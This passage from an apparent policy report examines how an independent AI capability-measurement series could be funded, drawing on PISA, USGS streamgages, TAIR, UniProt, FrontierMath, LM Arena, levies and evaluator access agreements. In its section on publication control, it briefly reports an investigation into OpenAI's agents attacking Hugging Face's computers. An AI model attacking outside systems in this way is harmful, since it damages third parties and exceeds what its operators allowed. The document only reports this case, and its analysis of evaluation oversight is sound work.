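The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. A country that joins for the 2029 round will pay the OECD €234,000 over three years towards the international work. It will also spend about €350,000 running the test in its own schools. Eighty countries paying the OECD at this rate would bring in about €6.2m a year, not far from the $8m cost of the AI series in the earlier example.

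OECD members and a few close partners pay by a formula instead. According to the OECD's *Participation Plan*, the annual fee is a minimum set by PISA's Governing Board plus an amount that depends on national income. Estonia's statement for 2025, in the OECD's *Advances on Assessed Contributions* (2024), lists €62,835 for PISA. Newcomers to the 2025 round were paying the OECD €70,000 a year.

In return, each country sends a senior official to the Governing Board, which decides the policy priorities and technical standards. Each country also learns how its own pupils compare with others. This is the main protection against free-riding, because a government that stays out can read other countries' results but has none for its own schools. The OECD runs a survey of adult skills, PIAAC, on similar terms, and its *How to join PIAAC* gives the fee for newcomers as €600,000 over five years.

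Some optional parts of PISA work like the advance subscriptions at the Nore. The OECD will provide extra help with analysis in 2029 for €220,000 a country, but only if at least five countries sign up. For other options, such as a questionnaire for teachers, the OECD says each country pays less as more join, because they share the contractor's basic fee. A government that wants one of these options therefore has a reason to recruit others.

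The international network of AI institutes, which governments set up in November 2024, is the natural place to try country shares for AI. Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya were among the first members. So far the members have mostly shared work, for instance by testing the same models in several languages and comparing methods.

Suppose ten governments shared an $8m series on PISA's formula, with a minimum of $200,000 each and the other $6m split in proportion to national income. A country with 1% of the group's income would pay $260,000. A country with half the income, roughly the United States' share in the network, would pay $3.2m. If that country left, the other nine would have to raise their payments by two-thirds to keep the series going. Poorer members might need help even with the minimum. When the OECD adapted PISA for developing countries, aid donors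 and the countries themselves shared the cost, according to its *Who pays for PISA-D*.

The larger problem is that AI measurements don't give each country a score of its own. GPT-5 has the same time horizon whether or not Canada pays. A fund could offer members tests in their own languages, or tests of models built by their own companies, but a government that mainly wants the general trend would get it free. Members would also get a vote on what to measure, which matters more to governments than to most users. However, the organization doing the measuring would be less independent if a board of officials chose the tasks than if the board only approved the budget.

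A shared fund would also need to raise its fees faster than PISA, whose basic fee for newcomers rose by 11% between the 2025 and 2029 rounds. If the organization keeping the series times people on ever-longer tasks, the cost of a new task set quadruples in eight months. If ten finance ministries have to approve each fee increase, the series could saturate before they agree.

### Matched money

The US Geological Survey (USGS) measures the level and flow of rivers with a national network of streamgages. Farmers, dam operators and flood forecasters use the data, which is free to everyone. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) Streamgaging Network* (2019) reports that Congress and about 1,400 partners outside the federal government provided $189.5m for the network in the 2018 financial year.

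A city or state that wants a streamgage signs an agreement with the USGS to share its cost. Federal matching money can cover up to half, but the average share paid by these partners rose from 50% in the early 1990s to 63% in 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A partner pays because it needs data from a particular stretch of river and may get none if it waits for somebody else to pay. The USGS points out that it runs the gauges under the same rules everywhere, so local money produces nationally comparable data. But partners have little reason to pay for a gauge that is useful only for national coverage, so Congress also funds a set of priority sites, which the USGS's *Federal Priority Streamgages (FPS)* describes as the intended backbone of the network.

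Matching funds could help pay for specialised parts of an AI series. Suppose an insurer would gain $60,000 a year from cybersecurity tasks that cost $100,000. It wouldn't buy them alone, but if a funder matched its contribution, it would pay only $50,000, less than it would gain. If the keeper of the series ran the tasks under its usual rules and published the results, everyone else would benefit too.

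The general trend is much harder to fund this way. In the earlier example, $100,000 of extra human baselines was worth only $12,500 to each of 20 users. With a 50% match, a single user would still pay $50,000. The match would have to cover 87.5% of the cost for that user to break even. A match can also waste money on users who would have paid the full price anyway, and the keeper can't easily tell who they are.

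### Membership fees

Computer makers have shared the cost of performance tests for decades. A group of workstation manufacturers founded the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) in 1988 because each company had been quoting whatever speed figures suited it. A newer organization, MLCommons, runs MLPerf, a set of tests that measure how fast computers train and run AI models. Both organizations charge membership fees, and members help write the rules and check one another's results before publication.

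A chip maker that doesn't join SPEC can still read the results, but it has less say over tests its customers will use to compare products. Rivals also have a strong reason to catch each other cheating. SPEC's model works because most of its members make the products it tests, so a series meant to be independent of such companies can't simply copy it. SPEC has replaced its processor tests several times since 1989, each time with new programs and a new scale. These changes matter little to buyers comparing this year's machines, but they break the long-term trend.

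People who only use the data can also be members. *Sustainable funding for biocuration* (Reiser, Berardini and colleagues, 2016) gives two examples. ICPSR, a social-science data archive whose members are mostly universities, charges a fee for privileged access to its data. arXiv, the website where physicists and mathematicians post papers before publication, is free to everyone and asks institutions to contribute. Members paid about a third of its running costs at the time, and its host institution paid the rest.

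If 80 banks, insurers, universities and ministries each paid $100,000 a year, they would cover the $8m annual cost of an AI series. If their fees covered only a third of the cost, as at arXiv, the keeper would need another $5.3m a year. Members would want something for their money, such as regular briefings and a chance to comment on new tasks. Letting them vote on whether to publish a result or drop a task would be riskier, because some members will own shares in the companies measured or depend on their products.

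### Subscriptions

The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR) is a database about the genes of *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that biologists use as the standard laboratory plant. Its staff read new research papers and enter the findings. Grant's *Plant Data, for a Price* reports that the US National Science Foundation once gave TAIR $1.6m a year but began phasing out the money in 2009. The funding ended on 31 August 2013.

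TAIR first asked companies to sponsor it voluntarily, so that it could stay open to everyone. TAIR's *Historical Record of Discussion on Transition to Subscriptions* names two companies and one research institute that signed up early. Reiser and colleagues, who worked for TAIR, concluded that voluntary payments always lag behind compulsory ones and reward free-riders. The four remaining staff founded a nonprofit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, and began requiring subscriptions from companies in 2013 and from universities in April 2014.

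They based university prices on how much each institution used the database:

feeᵢ = R × uᵢ / U

Here *R* is the total income TAIR needed, *uᵢ* is institution *i*'s use and *U* is total use. With *R* at $860,000, a university with 1% of the use would pay $8,600. TAIR then grouped institutions into four price bands and gave discounts to consortia and whole countries. Companies paid according to their size.

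Within a year, subscriptions were bringing in $860,000 a year, a little over half the old grant. By October 2015 the subscribers included China, Switzerland, 146 universities and other nonprofit institutions, ten companies and 240 individuals. The revenue shares that Reiser and colleagues report imply that the institutions paid about $3,200 each on average and the companies about $14,000. Nearly all the institutions (98%) renewed.

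Many TAIR users still didn't pay. Of the 57 institutions that used it most, 26 had their own subscriptions, compared with 46 of the 456 that used it least. These figures leave out institutions covered by national and consortium deals, but only about half of the internet addresses used to visit TAIR in September 2015 belonged to subscribing institutions. Light users could read a few pages a month for free, and all the data became free after a year.

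The fees don't seem to have driven many people away. Between comparable eight-week periods in 2013 and 2015, visits fell by 2% and page views rose. Visits might have grown without the fees, though, so the true loss could be larger. TAIR's *Celebrating 25 years of The Arabidopsis Information Resource* (2024) says that subscriptions have let the database thrive for a decade. That is TAIR's own judgement, but its survival for ten years after losing its main funder is good evidence that subscriptions can work.

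Reiser and colleagues warn that TAIR had a large established audience and no close substitute. What it sells is also hard to share, because a plant biologist may look up hundreds of genes a year and a colleague's copy of one page is little help. But the main result of an AI capability series is a single number for each model, which a subscriber can email to others.

### What the studies of scientific databases recommend

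Failures have been counted for biological databases, but not for carbon dioxide records. Reiser and colleagues cite a survey of 326 databases listed in 1997, which found that 62% were defunct 18 years later. The survivors tended to have long-term money from an institution or government, while the others had relied more on short grants. This doesn't prove that short grants caused the failures, since steady money would also be easier to get for a more useful database.

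The OECD's *Business models for sustainable research data repositories* looked at 48 repositories. According to CESSDA (2017), a consortium of European social-science archives, researchers interviewed the repositories' managers in 18 countries, then compared the economic effects of each source of income and how acceptable the main stakeholders found it. DRI's *OECD Report on Business Models for Sustainable Data Repositories* (2017), from Ireland's national digital repository, sets out the study's recommendations. Project grants are useful for starting a repository, but it will probably need different funding once it provides a regular service. Charging for access may reduce re-use of the data. The study also recommends matching income to what drives the costs.

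That last recommendation is a reason not to copy TAIR's pricing when measuring AI. TAIR charged heavier users more, but the cost of a capability series depends mostly on how long the tasks are and how many models the keeper tests. If models improved quickly while the number of readers stayed the same, a keeper that charged by use would have higher costs but no more income.

In *Funding knowledgebases*, Gabella, Durinx and Appel (2018) compared twelve ways to pay for UniProt, a protein database with about 83,000 users a month. They asked whether each one would allow open access, treat users fairly and stay stable, and what it depended on most. They then estimated whether each could raise €20m a year, somewhat more than UniProt's income at the time.

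| Source of income | Assumption | Estimated annual income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five large research funders | Each gives 0.1% of its life-science budget | €20m |
| Commercial licences | More than 15,000 companies pay €500 to €10,000 each | €20m |
| User subscriptions | Every monthly user pays €20 a month | €20m |
| Advertising | 56m page views a year | Up to €1.3m |
| Donations | 1% of users give about €13 each | €115,000 |

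The estimates for licences and subscriptions are optimistic, because Gabella and colleagues assume that charging doesn't change how many people use the database. If half the users left, a subscription of €20 a month would raise only €10m. The benefits seem large enough to justify a fee. EMBL-EBI's *Measuring the value and impact of UniProt* reports an estimated gain of €3,513 to €5,475 a year per user, and the subscription would cost 4 to 7% of that. But a scientist who saves a week of work may not have €240 in the budget for the subscription.

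From 1998, companies paid between €2,500 and €90,000 a year to use Swiss-Prot, UniProt's predecessor, which was free for academics. The licences brought in far more than the Swiss government's contribution, and by 2004 the Swiss-Prot group had grown to 80 people. Swiss-Prot became free for everyone again after joining a consortium that won an American grant. Gabella and colleagues say that companies preferred a compulsory licence to a voluntary contribution, which managers found hard to defend in their annual budgets.

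Gabella and colleagues favoured having research funders contribute, because this would keep the data free and spread the cost. They estimated that supporting all the main biological databases would cost €190m a year, less than 1% of the five funders' life-science budgets. All three researchers worked at the Swiss institute that helps run UniProt, so they had an interest in the answer. Their simplest version would leave America's National Institutes of Health (NIH) paying over three-quarters of UniProt's bill. One alternative groups funders into size bands and cuts the NIH's share to 49%. A government AI fund could limit its largest member's share in the same way.

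The OECD study advises against reserving a fixed percentage of research budgets, because costs will change and the percentage would be hard to choose and harder to alter. It predicted that repositories' unit costs would fall as the repositories grew and gained experience. The costs of AI measurement are rising, which is an equally good reason not to fix the percentage. Fixed percentages still have supporters, as the Global Biodata Coalition's *Innovative Funding Models for a Sustainable Biodata Future* notes.

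### Free data and paid access

Releasing the data free after a delay is one compromise between shutting out readers who can't pay and earning nothing from users. TAIR's one-year delay does limited harm because a gene's function doesn't change, so a year-old entry is usually still correct.

AI capability data go out of date much faster. If time horizons double every four months, the newest free result under a one-year delay would be an eighth of the current level. Historians could still use it, and forecasters could extend the old trend to the present. But if the pace changed, the public and any government without a subscription might not find out for a year. With a delay of only one month, however, the free figure would be about 16% too low, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's recent measurements.

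Most users wouldn't pay to avoid a one-month delay in receiving results, but investors who trade on new data would. For example, Thomson Reuters paid for the right to distribute the University of Michigan's survey of American consumer sentiment, and gave its subscribers the result five minutes before the public. Some high-speed traders paid extra to get it two seconds before the other subscribers. Thomson Reuters suspended the two-second advantage in July 2013, during an investigation by New York's attorney general.

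Selling early access could raise substantial money for an AI series, but it would make the keeper's income depend on results that move share prices. Staff would be under pressure to produce such results, and everyone else would have reason to suspect leaks. AI companies might also buy access to gain time to prepare a response. If public safety depends on some of the results, letting a hedge fund see them before a government would also be hard to justify.

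Selling services around free data causes fewer problems. The keeper could publish the chart for everyone at once and charge for a data feed, regular briefings or results broken down by type of task. Epoch AI already does some paid consulting alongside its free data. Sixty firms paying $50,000 a year each would bring in $3m. If serving them cost $1.2m, $1.8m would be left for the series, or 22.5% of its $8m cost. This is a better margin than private testing is likely to earn, because the keeper has already done most of the work for the public chart. The keeper could gradually move the most useful results into the paid version, so it should decide what will stay free before it has customers.

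### Demand from insurers, banks and investors

In one encouraging example, American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings free. Safer cars mean fewer claims, and the insurers don't make the cars being tested. The institute also makes its tests harder as cars improve. In 2012 it added a new frontal crash test, and many models that had done well on the old one scored badly.

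AI insurers have weaker reasons to do the same. A car insurer already pays for crashes, while an insurer worried about AI can often exclude AI risks from its policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. An insurer that offers cover also needs to know how a particular customer uses a particular system. The general trend would help it decide how quickly to revise its prices, but competitors could use the same public chart, so much of the gain would go to customers.

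Banks have a similar need for detail. A bank that uses an AI model to check loan applications has to show its regulator that the model works for that purpose, and a time horizon on software tasks does little to show that. Lenders and investors who finance AI companies care more about the general trend, since their returns depend on how fast the technology improves, and they can afford to pay for measuring it.

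The British institute's donation to METR and the European AI Office's contract with it show that governments will pay something towards independent measurement. There is no comparable public sign of insurers, banks or investors paying to keep a general AI capability series going. Their attention to METR's chart, which is free, doesn't show that they would pay for it.

An organization that maintains AI trend data could find out which firms might pay for it before spending much on a sales team. TAIR used a year of website records to identify 685 institutions that might pay and to measure how much each one used its database. A similar count of visits to an AI chart would miss people who see the chart only in screenshots, but it would show which firms return for the underlying data. The organization could then offer those firms a one-year contract for a data feed and briefings. Twelve contracts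 at $50,000 each would bring in $600,000, and renewals the next year would show whether the firms found the service useful.

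## Money and model access from AI companies

Insurers and banks may never pay for a general capability series, but AI companies could easily afford one. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) puts the top companies' capital spending at $19bn to $100bn. An $8m series would cost a company at the bottom of that range about 0.04% of its capital spending. The companies also control the models. It seems fair that whoever builds a risky technology should help pay for measuring it.

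AI companies also care more than anyone about the results. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. But an organisation that measures AI capabilities can favour a company that funds it without committing fraud, because many of its decisions could reasonably go either way, such as whether a suspicious success was cheating or whether a faulty task should stay in the suite. There were so few long tasks when Claude Opus 4.6 was measured that a decision about one of them could have moved its time horizon by several hours.

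The pressure on a keeper depends on the size of the payment and on what happens to it after an unwelcome result:

expected loss = annual payment × rise in the chance of losing it

If a company pays $2m of a measuring organization's $8m budget, and an embarrassing result makes the company 30 percentage points more likely to stop paying, publishing that result loses the organization an average of $600,000 in funding. That would pay for two engineers at $300,000 each. If a law guaranteed the same $2m regardless of the results, publishing would not reduce the organization's funding.

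AI companies can support a keeper in four ways. A company can commission a particular piece of work. It can contribute voluntarily to the keeper's general budget, though it can later stop. It can provide in-kind access, which means free use of its models or computing. It can also pay a levy, a compulsory charge set by rule, which is the only form of support outside the company's control.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

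The best-documented commission is FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. Epoch released it in November 2024, when the leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. The same day, Epoch publicly acknowledged OpenAI's involvement for the first time, in a line added to the FrontierMath paper thanking the company for its support.

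Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known either. After a LessWrong post raised the issue in January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around o3's launch. He accepted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

Epoch then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. The company could see the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of about 50 problems that Epoch was still finishing. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the material, but only verbally. Epoch kept the right to test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores.

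No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke its promise not to train on the answers. But it could still use them to compare versions of a model and develop the best one further, which its competitors couldn't do. For four months, the only available score for o3 was the 25% reported by OpenAI, which had paid for the test. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. The difference doesn't prove cheating, because OpenAI's score came from an earlier version that used more computing on an older set of problems.

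A holdout set can expose a large unfair advantage but not a small one. Suppose a model would honestly solve 25% of all the problems. With 250 problems that the company has seen in full and 50 with hidden solutions, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points:

√(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.25 × 0.75/50) ≈ 0.067

An unfair gain of less than about 13 points could therefore be mistaken for chance. A larger holdout set would make smaller gains detectable, but the company would get less of what it had paid for.

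Epoch promised that in future it would tell contributors about industry funding and data access from the start. OpenAI also funded the fourth and hardest tier of FrontierMath, but Epoch withheld 20 of the 50 problems from the company. In *Funders*, Epoch AI now commits to disclosing all research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry. Epoch also considers whether it will have full editorial independence before it accepts a project. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants and uses the profits mainly to subsidise its public research.

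The same page lists two more FrontierMath projects with OpenAI in 2026: an audit of the data and a program to check answers to open problems. It also lists model evaluations with Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small pilot with Anthropic. Working for competing companies makes Epoch less dependent on any one of them. But the page gives no amounts and may omit engagements worth less than $30,000, so readers can't calculate how much of Epoch's income comes from AI companies. The page's entry for the original benchmark also doesn't mention that OpenAI owns the problems.

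OpenAI's commission of FrontierMath didn't cover everything the benchmark needed later. In March 2025, Coefficient Giving provided $70,000 for improvements. A company that commissions a benchmark gets most of what it wants once the benchmark is ready, so it has less reason to pay for upkeep.

### Commercial leaderboards

LM Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, ranks models by public vote. In each contest, which the site calls a battle, a visitor enters a request, sees the answers of two unnamed models and votes for the better one.

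In April 2025, researchers from the AI company Cohere and several universities and institutes published a critique called *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Their main charge, according to BetaKit's *Cohere Labs head calls “unreliable” AI leaderboard rankings a “crisis”*, is that LM Arena let large developers test many versions of a model privately and withdraw the weaker scores. The researchers found that Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

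Choosing the highest-scoring of the 27 versions would help Meta even if all of them were equally good. If each private score had a typical random error of ten rating points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release should gradually remove that luck, but not the benefit of choosing the version voters like most, which may not be the most capable. Meta had also submitted a version of Llama 4 that was tuned to please voters and differed from the one it released. LM Arena said this wasn't what it expected from developers and changed its policy.

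The researchers also analysed more than 2.8 million battles over five months. According to Live Science's *AI benchmarking platform is helping top companies rig their model performances*, they estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%, an average of only 0.36% each. Comparing the companies' shares with that average exaggerates the gap somewhat, because each company has several models. But a developer that sees more votes can learn more about what voters like.

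LM Arena denied treating anyone unfairly. It said its policy of allowing tests before release had been public for some time, and it listed what it considered factual errors in the study. The critics had a commercial interest too, since Cohere develops models that compete with those at the top of the ranking. They proposed fairly modest changes, asking LM Arena to limit the number of private versions, ban the withdrawal of scores, distribute battles more fairly and disclose which models it removes.

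Limiting how many private versions a company can test matters even more for measuring a trend than for ranking models. If every company went from testing one version to testing 27, the top scores could rise by about two standard errors without any real progress. Going from 27 to 100 would add only about half a standard error. A chart could therefore show a sudden improvement when companies began testing many versions, but little further improvement from testing even more.

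LM Arena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025, and by December it reported annualised sales of about $30m. This shows that private testing (see the section on private supply) can bring in more than the cost of an $8m series. But many of the buyers also appear in the ranking, and a keeper with such customers would risk losing sales whenever it tightened its rules.

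### Three ways to keep payers at a distance

In 1980, carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency set up the Health Effects Institute, and carmakers have helped pay for its research into the harm their products cause ever since. The agency and the industry usually each provide about half of its core funding. An independent board runs the institute, and its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate prosecutor. One scientific committee chooses and oversees studies of air pollution. A separate committee, which has no part in choosing the studies, reviews the results, and the institute publishes that committee's commentary with each study.

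The institute has published findings that carmakers disliked. In the 1990s, two large studies linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, and industry groups demanded the underlying data. The institute chose a new team to re-analyse the data, which largely confirmed the link in 2000. In 2015 the institute published a result more welcome to carmakers, that rats breathing exhaust from new diesel engines for most of their lives didn't develop lung cancer from it. It also corrected its own work after researchers found that a software setting had distorted an important study of daily deaths, publishing new analyses in 2003 that roughly halved the estimated effect of particles. A body that simply served carmakers would be unlikely to have published the 2000 results, though these cases don't rule out that money influenced the institute's choice of questions.

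The institute's balanced funding works because the regulator and the industry often want different results. If either withdrew, the institute would lose half its money and some of its credibility. An AI measurement series could copy the arrangement with $4m a year from companies and $4m a year from a government. The balance would be weaker if the government wanted its AI companies to look strong, because both funders might then want the same results.

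American accounting standards rely on a levy. Until 2002, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes the rules for company accounts, depended on sales of publications and voluntary contributions, including from companies and accounting firms that had to follow its rules. After the Enron scandal, Congress replaced the contributions with a compulsory accounting support fee on companies whose shares trade publicly. Each company's fee depends on its market value:

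feeᵢ = F × mᵢ / M

Here *F* is the total fee for the year, *mᵢ* is the average market value of company *i* and *M* is the combined value of all the companies that pay. A company worth 2% of *M* pays 2% of the fee, and it can't reduce its bill by complaining about a new standard. Very small companies pay nothing. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal stock market regulator, reviews the budget each year.

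The board tried to make companies count employees' stock options as an expense both before and after the change. In 1994 it dropped the plan after heavy lobbying by companies and an 88 to 9 Senate vote against it. In 2004, with the levy in place, it adopted a similar rule, although the House had voted 312 to 111 to block much of it. The levy probably helped, but the Enron scandal had also weakened the companies' case, and many companies had already started to count options as an expense voluntarily.

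The levy gave less protection against politicians. At a hearing in March 2009, members of Congress told the board's chairman to relax rules that were making banks report large losses during the financial crisis, and threatened to legislate if he didn't. The board relaxed them three weeks later.

Carmakers don't fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, the car insurers' crash-test body. The institute usually buys its test cars from dealers, so a carmaker can't easily send it a specially strengthened one. In the frontal crash test it added in 2012, only three of the first 11 models earned one of the top two grades. Models from Mercedes-Benz, Audi and Lexus received the lowest grade.

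The institute is independent of carmakers, but insurers' priorities influence what it tests. For years it also crashed cars at low speed to compare repair bills, which matter more to insurers than to safety researchers. This bias did little harm because buyers also benefit from cheaper repairs. AI insurers have less reason to pay for such tests, but researchers who track AI capabilities can still follow the institute's practice of testing what ordinary customers buy.

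### A pooled fund for AI assessments

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the organisations that assess their models. A company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which comes to between $9.5m and $50m at the spending levels they give. They compare this amount with the average audit fees of large American companies. Philanthropists could also contribute.

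An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from the industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, including experience and good security, and approve methods that could change as the technology advanced. Assessors would get enough access to the models and a protected way to report interference. Each would work with a company for a set period before another assessor took over. In the long run, Koivula and Tlaie want formal accreditation, lower insurance premiums for companies that undergo credible assessments, and clear legal liability for harm caused by AI.

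The proposed rate would raise far more than a capability series needs. A single company with capital spending of $16bn would owe $8m. The cost of timing people on ever-longer tasks will eventually grow faster than capital spending, but a fund of this size could still pay for several sets of month-long tasks.

Its weakness is that contributions start out voluntary. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, to recruit the founding members and provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. A company that disliked the results could leave, and its competitors might then ask why they should keep paying. An arm's-length arrangement can also change. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, originally ran the safety fund, but the forum later took over its management.

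Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the charge. A cloud company that builds data centres would owe more than an AI company that rents the same computers to train its models. Companies don't normally report capital spending on general-purpose AI separately, so the fund would have to negotiate the figure or accept each company's own calculation. A charge on all spending on AI computing, owned or rented, would treat these companies more equally, but it would need an auditor and rules against counting the same computers twice.

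The plan rotates assessors to stop them from getting too close to a company. A capability series would need a different rule, because changing its keeper every few years could break the trend. The fund could instead rotate the people who review the keeper's methods and borderline decisions. It would also have to reserve money for the series, since separate assessments of new models will usually seem more urgent.

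The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 accepted independent evaluation as one of its four measures. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* notes that the accord doesn't specify how these evaluations should work. The accord also isn't legally enforceable, so it gives a keeper no better claim on the companies' money than the Koivula and Tlaie plan does.

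### Free model use

METR has become stricter about money from the industry. In *FYI*, an earlier fundraising appeal, METR said it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. On an $8m budget, that limit would have allowed almost $4m a year from people whose shares might gain or lose value because of METR's results. According to *Why donate?*, METR now can't accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies, or gifts made at their direction. Without the second restriction, an employee could ask a charitable fund to make the donation.

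The rule makes it harder for METR to raise money, because employees of AI companies are among the people most likely to understand its work and have money to give. In the earlier appeal, METR said it competes for staff with those companies, whose pay was rising quickly, and that fundraising limited its hiring to some extent. METR can keep the rule more easily than a new organisation could because it has a broad set of donors.

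METR does accept free use of models. In the same appeal, it said this created a conflicting incentive, because companies gave it access for evaluations and several also gave it continuing access for other research. METR's *Featured Research* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that provide access and tokens. METR uses the tokens for both engineering and testing models.

Free model access could be worth more than many cash grants. At $100 a run, testing 12 models a year on the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 would cost about $1.6m. Testing them on 30 long tasks at $2,400 a run would cost about $5.2m, or 65% of an $8m budget. The access probably costs the company much less, because it loses the full price only if it could have sold the same computing to someone else.

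Free use also gives companies a form of influence that a donor doesn't have. If a keeper's engineers rely on one company's model daily, losing access would slow the whole organisation, including its tests of competitors' models. A keeper could limit this risk by paying for the models its staff use to write software and accepting free tokens only to test the models of the company that provides them. It could also publish the value of what it receives from each company, so that readers can see whether the gift was worth $50,000 or $5m.

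Free tokens can also affect which models appear in a series. If one company covers the cost of testing and another doesn't, a series maintainer short of money will be tempted to test the first company's models more often and more thoroughly. This could distort the trend even if every result were reported honestly.

### Control over what the keeper publishes

Evaluators and AI companies now negotiate mainly over the right to publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed editorial independence. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic said this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full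 text of reports.

The companies reasonably feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors, but evaluators may need the same information to judge how dangerous a model is. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

Anthropic settled on three levels of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators at the first level do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those at the second see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can remove certain information. METR, at the third level, has similar publication rights and nearly the same access as an employee. Six of its staff have desks and company computers at Anthropic. Anthropic can't veto their findings, and they can publicly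 object to a redaction without revealing what it covered.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the categories Anthropic can redact are narrow and agreed in advance. The six evaluators work separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with the company. Anthropic also requires evaluators to hold no shares in it and to have no financial or operational dependence on it. That last condition is hard to reconcile with large amounts of free tokens. Organisations can have conflicts from shares too. Epoch invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI companies as part of a diversified portfolio. This is a much weaker conflict than a stake in one tested company, but an organisation whose charts move share prices would do better to hold no AI shares.

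METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic was subject to older and broader terms, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

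His second reason is a serious one, because publishing ways to speed up AI development could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. But an outside reader can't tell which redactions served this purpose and which only protected Anthropic's business. Another organisation with no commercial interest could read the full version in confidence and say whether the evidence supported METR's conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi suggests that Congress should obtain the full report.

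The removed evidence was relevant to the capability trend. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump with no other change of pace. The unreleased models made that much harder to argue. An organization that tracks the trend using only public models may therefore notice an acceleration months after the companies do.

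METR has criticised Anthropic even though it relies on the company for access. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought the company's survey of model use had too small a sample and poorly framed questions. In November it said that a later public report from Anthropic understated how much the company's progress was speeding up. METR didn't lose its access over the May review, since its staff moved into Anthropic's offices that autumn. In November Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so investors may have liked a finding of faster progress even though safety researchers found it alarming.

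Access can influence a report even when no company pays or vetoes anything. A list of donors doesn't show this influence, so it is useful when evaluators disclose it. In August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had attacked the computers of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but the researchers spent six days there over three visits after pointing out gaps in the data. They told Reuters they had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after comments from OpenAI, but that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also said they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents, and that this had affected their decisions about drafting and redaction.

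Some redactions have little effect on a report's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers can judge from such a statement roughly how much they are missing. Whoever maintains a capability trend could attach one to every result that uses private data, and leave a result out of the main trend when the company has removed the evidence needed to check it.

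### Which safeguards work

A fixed formula best protects a keeper's income from the companies it measures. Under the accounting fee, a company pays the same amount even if it dislikes a decision. The formula has to be compulsory. It should also cover several years of rising costs, so that the keeper doesn't have to ask for more money when its results are controversial. A legislature has to create the levy, and can later repeal it or threaten the keeper, as Congress threatened the accounting board.

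A separate board works well alongside a formula but less well without one, because it can't replace the money if a company paying half the budget leaves. At the Health Effects Institute, the funders don't choose the studies, and different people choose and review them. The same division would suit an AI series. The board could approve the budget, the keeper's staff could choose the tasks and score the models, and outside reviewers could check disputed decisions.

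The right to publish matters most when a keeper works inside a company. The contract needs to include that right before the work starts, along with a short list of permitted redactions and a deadline for the company's comments. FrontierMath shows why the contract should also let the keeper disclose who funds the work and what the funder can see. No contract can stop a keeper from worrying about whether it will be invited back, as METR and Redwood did.

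Paying list price for public models removes most of that worry. This would be expensive, at $1.6m to $5.2m a year in the examples above, but it lets the keeper use the same product as any other customer. Artificial Analysis, which runs a commercial leaderboard, says it also tests models through accounts that developers can't easily identify. Like buying a crash-test car from a dealer, this makes it harder for a company to give the tester special treatment.

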